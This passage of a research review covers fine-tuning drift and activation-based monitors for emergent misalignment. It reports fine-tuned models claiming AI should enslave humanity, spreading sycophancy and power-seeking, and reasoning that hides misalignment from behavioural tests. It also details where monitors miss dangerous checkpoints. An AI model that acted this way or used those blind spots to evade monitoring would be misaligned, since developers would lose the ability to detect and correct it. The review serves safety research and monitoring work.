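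Their remedy is self-distillation. They train for one epoch on familiar facts, freeze that model as a teacher, and penalise later divergence from its output probabilities. This reduced the loss of old facts to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones.

To find out why learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. Two intermediate versions replaced parts of the invented names with parts of the codes. Before teaching the model 10,000 of these facts, the team measured how similar its activations for each kind of name were to its activations for real cities.

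| Invented names | Cosine with real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order was visible in the activations in advance, so this is a kind of forecast, though with only four groups. The number of facts mattered much less than the kind of name they were about. A million facts about random codes caused a drop of at most 4 points, while a million about realistic names caused a drop of 39.

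Kaplan and colleagues then tracked drift for known cities at a middle layer, measured as one minus the cosine similarity with the original activation. In every condition, drift reached about 5 per cent (an angle of 18 degrees) in the first epoch. It continued to about 11 per cent (27 degrees) with realistic names and ordinary SFT, but stopped near 5 per cent with random codes and with self-distillation on the realistic names. A penalty on weight movement, tuned to about the same strength as self-distillation, left forgetting near 10 points.

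So the extra drift appeared where forgetting was severe and was absent in the two conditions that avoided it. That is better evidence than a correlation across finished models, because the researchers changed one ingredient at a time. It still doesn't establish that the drift did the damage. Kaplan and colleagues' own mathematical account produces forgetting without any drift in the old activations. They treat the model as a memory that links each place's activation $k$ to the output direction $u$ of its country. Learning that place $j$ is in country $a_j$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old city $h$ by

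$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, because their activations are alike. The derivation holds both activations fixed, so the whole effect comes from a changed readout. Drift could accompany this process in a real network without being the cause of the errors.

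### Protecting the main directions in the weights

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* limits drift with the penalty on the weights described earlier. For an original matrix $W_0$ with top $k$ singular vectors $U_k$ and $V_k$, it is

$$\lambda\,\lVert U_k^\top (W - W_0) V_k \rVert_F^2.$$

With $k = 0$ this is ordinary SFT, and with all the singular vectors it penalises every change to the matrix equally. The researchers trained three instruct models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks outside it, covering science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. These are the average scores for two of the models:

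| Protected directions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 55.3 | 17.6 | 40.6 |
| None | 37.8 | 51.1 | 25.7 | 41.6 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 26.0 | 45.2 |
| 2,048 | 38.4 | 54.6 | 24.0 | 43.0 |
| All | 37.1 | 55.2 | 18.2 | 41.1 |

In Qwen, more protection kept the other scores closer to their starting values, as would be expected if drift caused changes in behaviour. But with everything protected, both models' mathematics scores also ended near their starting values, and a model that has barely learned anything will behave much as it did before. The setting with 768 directions is more informative, because both models learned at least as much mathematics as under ordinary SFT. In Qwen, this setting prevented a loss of about two points on the other tests compared with ordinary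 SFT. In Llama, it moved the other scores further from their starting values than ordinary SFT did, improving them.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, provides a counterexample. The study also tried Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weakens the training signal from tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The average activations of the model trained this way often moved furthest from the original, while those of the rotation-preserving model stayed among the closest. On the other tests, averaged over four attempts, the Dynamic Fine-Tuning model lost 3.5 points and the rotation-preserving model lost 4.6. On the safety benchmark, the Dynamic Fine-Tuning model kept its original score of about 66, while the rotation-preserving model fell to 61. The ranking reverses when a question counts as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, so which model changed less depends on the scoring method.

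None of these methods changes the activations alone. The KL penalty and self-distillation constrain the outputs, and the rotation penalty constrains the weights, so each could preserve behaviour in a way that affects drift only as a side effect. A more direct test would copy the original model's activations for one concept into the tuned model and check whether the old behaviour returned. Another would extend the penalty on the refusal direction to other concepts, add a control with random directions, and compare models that had learned the same amount.

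Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of a model, so the activations in all earlier layers stayed exactly the same on any given text. This reduced how much unsafe advice spread to other subjects, but it made almost no difference for sycophancy. Models trained to flatter people on legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport whether the training had changed the first three layers or the last three. In the models where only the last three layers changed, a monitor reading a middle layer would have recorded no drift on a fixed set of prompts.

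## Detecting emergent misalignment during fine-tuning from internal drift

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) recounts a well-known example in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. In answer to unrelated questions, the model then claimed, for instance, that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the change.

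A developer could watch for emergent misalignment by pausing training at intervals to question the model, but that means generating and grading many answers each time. Reading the model's activations would take less computation. This method would work only if the activations change differently when misalignment is developing than during ordinary fine-tuning.

### Seven directions and a drift vector

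*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for four instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

Before any fine-tuning, they fix a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For harmlessness, five system prompts tell the model to be safe and five tell it to disregard safety. Each prompt is combined with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 activations per set of prompts, taken at the last token before the reply. The direction is the difference between the two sets' averages, scaled to length 1. They use one layer per model, where adding the directions changes the generated text strongly but leaves it coherent.

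Every ten training steps, they run the model on 115 neutral prompts, such as "What's your favorite type of music and why?", and average the activations. If $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$ and $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$, the drift along that trait is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \frac{d_t^\top\big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)} \rVert}.$$

The denominator makes results comparable across models, whose typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80. The seven results, one per trait, form the drift vector. A checkpoint might have −0.20 for harmlessness, +0.08 for power-seeking and smaller changes for the other five traits.

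The next step is to find out which drift vectors accompany bad behaviour. The team fine-tuned each model on each of four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly benign mixture that included some answers to harmful requests, and school mathematics. Three runs per dataset and 13 checkpoints per run gave 156 checkpoints for each model. At every checkpoint the model answered 72 open questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of gradable answers that score below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The team then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this rate from the drift vector. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6 per cent.

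Once calibrated, the monitor works without generated answers or a judge. But calibration takes as many behavioural tests as 12 complete training runs would need, so the method saves work only for someone who fine-tunes the same model many times.

### The test on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets they had not used to calibrate it: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The 36 runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 had a measured misalignment rate above 6 per cent. The monitor missed 4 of these (1.8 per cent) and raised a false alarm at 5 of the other 251 (2.0 per cent). Its AUROC was 0.989.

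The low rate of false alarms is largely due to one easy dataset. None of the 12 runs on number sequences became misaligned, and they account for 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints and no false alarms. The other 24 runs all became misaligned, and their 95 safe checkpoints produced all five false alarms, a rate of about 5 per cent. These alarms always came before the run first crossed the threshold, so a developer might even welcome them. Only 12 runs stayed safe throughout, and the absence of false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to 22 per cent for such runs, even if the runs are treated as independent.

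The table compares the monitor with alternatives. For each baseline, it shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| Input to the alarm | Missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
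| Distance along the main axis of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total length of activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits matters. Monitors using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 37 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and those using seven random directions missed 44 per cent. The choice of regressor matters too, because a linear model using the monitor's original seven traits missed 17 per cent and had a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent. The monitor may not need all seven traits, since using honesty alone it missed only 2.8 per cent.

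The monitor did much worse on a stricter test within the calibration data. When the team fitted it to three of the four datasets and tested it on the fourth, its average accuracy over dangerous and safe checkpoints was 71.7 per cent. With harmful medical advice left out, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen and Gemma. A random forest predicts by averaging rates in its training data, and the remaining datasets contained no Qwen or Gemma checkpoint above 6 per cent, so the monitor could hardly have caught them.

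So the monitor needs examples of the model misbehaving, though not necessarily on the same subject. When its calibration data included stories that endorse reckless sports but no harmful professional advice, it missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints on three advice datasets.

The directions might carry over because the fine-tuned models share internal components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output cut misaligned answers from 39 to 23 per cent, from 51 to 13 and from 42 to 11. The test used only nine prompts, but replacing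 random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

### How early the alarm comes

In four of the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm first went off before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6 per cent. It went off at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in four. The average lead was only 0.4 training steps, as expected, because the random forest learned to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. Training it to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later would test more directly whether drift precedes misalignment.

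The crossing point is also uncertain. Four misaligned answers out of 72 is 5.6 per cent and five is 6.9 per cent, so a single answer can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous. For a model with a true rate of 6 per cent, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. Noise in the behavioural test could easily explain the four early alarms and the four late ones.

An alarm that goes off as misbehaviour begins can still be useful if the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps while fine-tuning them on insecure code. On average, the models did 93 per cent of their learning on the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it entirely and kept at least 90 per cent of task performance.

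### Why the amount of drift is not enough

Across the final checkpoints of the calibration runs, a single axis accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variance in the drift vectors. Models that move along it become less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking, as measured by their activations. Nearly all the datasets, including school mathematics, push Llama and Gemma in this direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 between the drift and the axis. Since the direction hardly differs between datasets, it seems natural to measure only the distance.

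Two Llama runs had both moved about 0.49 along the axis, but the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time, and the one trained on subtly wrong advice did so 29.2 per cent of the time. An alarm based on this distance would respond the same way to both. Their full drift vectors differ, however. Even when a drift vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the axis, its component at right angles to the axis is a fifth of its length, so two runs can differ in ways that the distance along the axis doesn't measure.

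This pair can't show that the seven-trait monitor would separate new cases, because its calibration data included insecure code. A matched control from Nghiem and colleagues is better evidence. They took a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. They then trained separate copies of the four models on the two versions. The reckless stories led to misalignment rates between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent, depending on the model, and the safe ones to at most 0.5 per cent.

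In Llama, the safe stories produced 72 per cent as much drift as the reckless ones, but the monitor's predicted misalignment rate was only 21 per cent as high. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of the dangerous ones and falsely flagged 0.9 per cent of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. All the misses were close to the threshold.

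Benign drift also builds up over a long run. During 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, no model crossed 6 per cent, yet an alarm that used only distance along the main axis flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues added the step number and the distance per step as inputs and calibrated the alarm on another long benign run. The false alarms disappeared in three models and fell to 2.8 per cent in Gemma.

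### Where calibration fails

The results above all come from LoRA. In full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, distance along the main axis levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. After that, the distance no longer shows how far misalignment has progressed, and a monitor that checks the model every 10 steps misses the rise.

The monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning and raised no false alarms. Its AUC was still 0.931, so it mostly ranked the checkpoints correctly, but the rates it predicted were too low. As with the probes that kept their AUC after an update, the threshold caused the errors. A threshold set at a predicted rate of 3.5 per cent would have missed only 8.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, but the researchers needed the test results to find it.

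A new model may also need its own calibration. The random forest fitted to the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen2.5-14B but none in Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size. Refitting it to Qwen2.5-14B's runs cut the miss rate to 16.4 per cent.

The monitor fails completely if the model is already misaligned when training begins. Drift starts at zero for every model, so a harmful model that stays harmful may not drift at all. In the test of this case, the alarm never went off, and recalibration couldn't keep both misses and false alarms low.

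### Oscillating weights and no reproducible transition

In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned in *An Emergent Mirage* whether emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. They report that earlier work found a sharp transition in the LoRA weights as a model became misaligned. They looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while training it in three stages that alternated between risky and prudent financial advice, starting with either type.

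For each LoRA vector $v$, they compared the movement before and after step $t$:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big).$$

$c_t$ is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and 1 if they reverse direction. In the first phase, $c_t$ jumped near step 200, but this didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment or recur in later phases. $c_t$ rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse, with larger swings in later phases.

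| | Nghiem and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Activations on 115 prompts | LoRA weights |
| Quantity | Distance from the start along seven directions | Change of course between nearby steps |
| Models | Four of 7–9 billion parameters, two of 14 billion | One of 14 billion |
| Training | One dataset per run | Harmful and safe data in turn |
| Behavioural test | 72 questions, one answer each | 8 questions, 50 answers each |
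| Link to behaviour | Fitted on some datasets, tested on others | Comparison of the two curves |

The results are compatible because $c_t$ measures changes in direction, while the trait monitor measures position. Suppose the weights zigzag, moving by $(1, 1)$, then $(1, -1)$, then $(1, 1)$ again. Every turn is a right angle, so $c_t$ stays at 0 even though the first coordinate rises steadily. If that coordinate tracks misalignment, a monitor that reads it will clearly show the increase.

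The results from Rao and colleagues undermine the idea of detecting misalignment by waiting for an abrupt change in the weights. An alarm triggered by sudden turns would also go off during safe training, and in their runs it would not have reliably warned of misalignment.

In Rao and colleagues' experiments, 40 prudent examples at first seemed to cure the model, and a second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the prudent answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. A similar difference might help the trait monitor in the extreme-sports test, where the two sets of stories share their prompts but may differ in length or style. Running the monitor through the length-matched cycles would show whether the drift vector reverts when the behaviour does.

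### Readings that move after any fine-tuning

In October 2026, Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' code to measure the same seven traits in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models were trained on 6,000 medical questions, with the share of harmful answers varied from none to all. Kaplan also asked the models whether they would take resources or access beyond what a task required, and counted only a clear refusal as aligned.

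Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, so Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. All figures below are changes relative to the copy trained only on correct advice. The reading is a percentage of the change in the copy trained only on harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Power-seeking reading | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
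| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

The reading closely follows the share of harmful answers, but the comparison with correct advice hides a large shift shared by all the copies. In Qwen, training only on correct advice shifted the reading about twice as much as harmful answers added on top of that. For example, if correct advice moves the reading by 2 units, fully harmful advice moves it by 3, so two-thirds of the total shift is unrelated to harm. A threshold that ignores the shared shift will flag a harmless medical fine-tune. Kaplan's remedy is the benign comparison run recommended earlier. Small differences still mean little, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20 per cent of the full harmful shift.

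Nghiem and colleagues' alarm is partly protected against this problem because it combines seven readings and its calibration includes benign mathematics. Some alarms on correct advice would also be justified. After training on such advice, Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests, and Qwen with reasoning off refused 31 points fewer. Kaplan treats these results as exploratory, but they suggest that the readings may sometimes detect a real loss of safety from training on data that look harmless.

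Behavioural tests can miss early signs of misalignment when the model reasons before answering. At 75 per cent harmful data, someone who checked an alarm by testing Qwen with reasoning on would have found almost no change and dismissed the alarm. With reasoning off, the same model's rate of aligned answers fell by 30 points. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off unfinished, masked about four-fifths of the change. The activations contained a warning that the test with reasoning on missed, but a behavioural test with reasoning off also detected the change, and it needs no access to the activations.

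At 7.5 per cent harmful data, the power-seeking reading had not changed. This fits the earlier finding that narrow training data leaves weaker traces when mixed with ordinary text.

### Early reorganisation while refusal stays flat

The trait monitor averages activations before it measures them, so it can't detect a rearrangement that leaves the average unchanged. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) studied such rearrangements in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. Persistent homology grows a sphere around each activation and records the scales at which separate groups merge and loops appear and fill in. Comparing these records from successive checkpoints shows how fast the arrangement is changing. Because the method depends only on distances between activations, it can't detect a shift that moves them all by the same vector, which the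 trait monitor can.

The team applied SFT to three base models (TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B) and one instruct model, Phi-3-mini. The training data encouraged helpful answers, harmless answers or both. Reorganisation was fastest near the start, within the first 20 steps in Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral. But the base models refused about 2 to 3 per cent of harmful requests throughout, while Phi-3's refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40 per cent.

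An alarm triggered by this early burst would go off in almost any fine-tune. It would also give the developer little information about the cause, because the burst looked statistically the same for all three kinds of data in the three base models, which the team trained repeatedly with different random seeds.

The base models' next-token probabilities changed even while their refusal rates stayed flat. The team measured refusal on 60 prompts, so 2 to 3 per cent is only one or two refusals, and a base model can change a great deal without starting to refuse. Malhotra and colleagues compared the timing of reorganisation and the change in output in nine combinations of model and training data. Reorganisation peaked five steps before the change in output in five of them and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Checkpoints were five steps apart, so the true lead could be shorter. The models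 were learning to be helpful or harmless, and the change that followed reorganisation was a general change in output.
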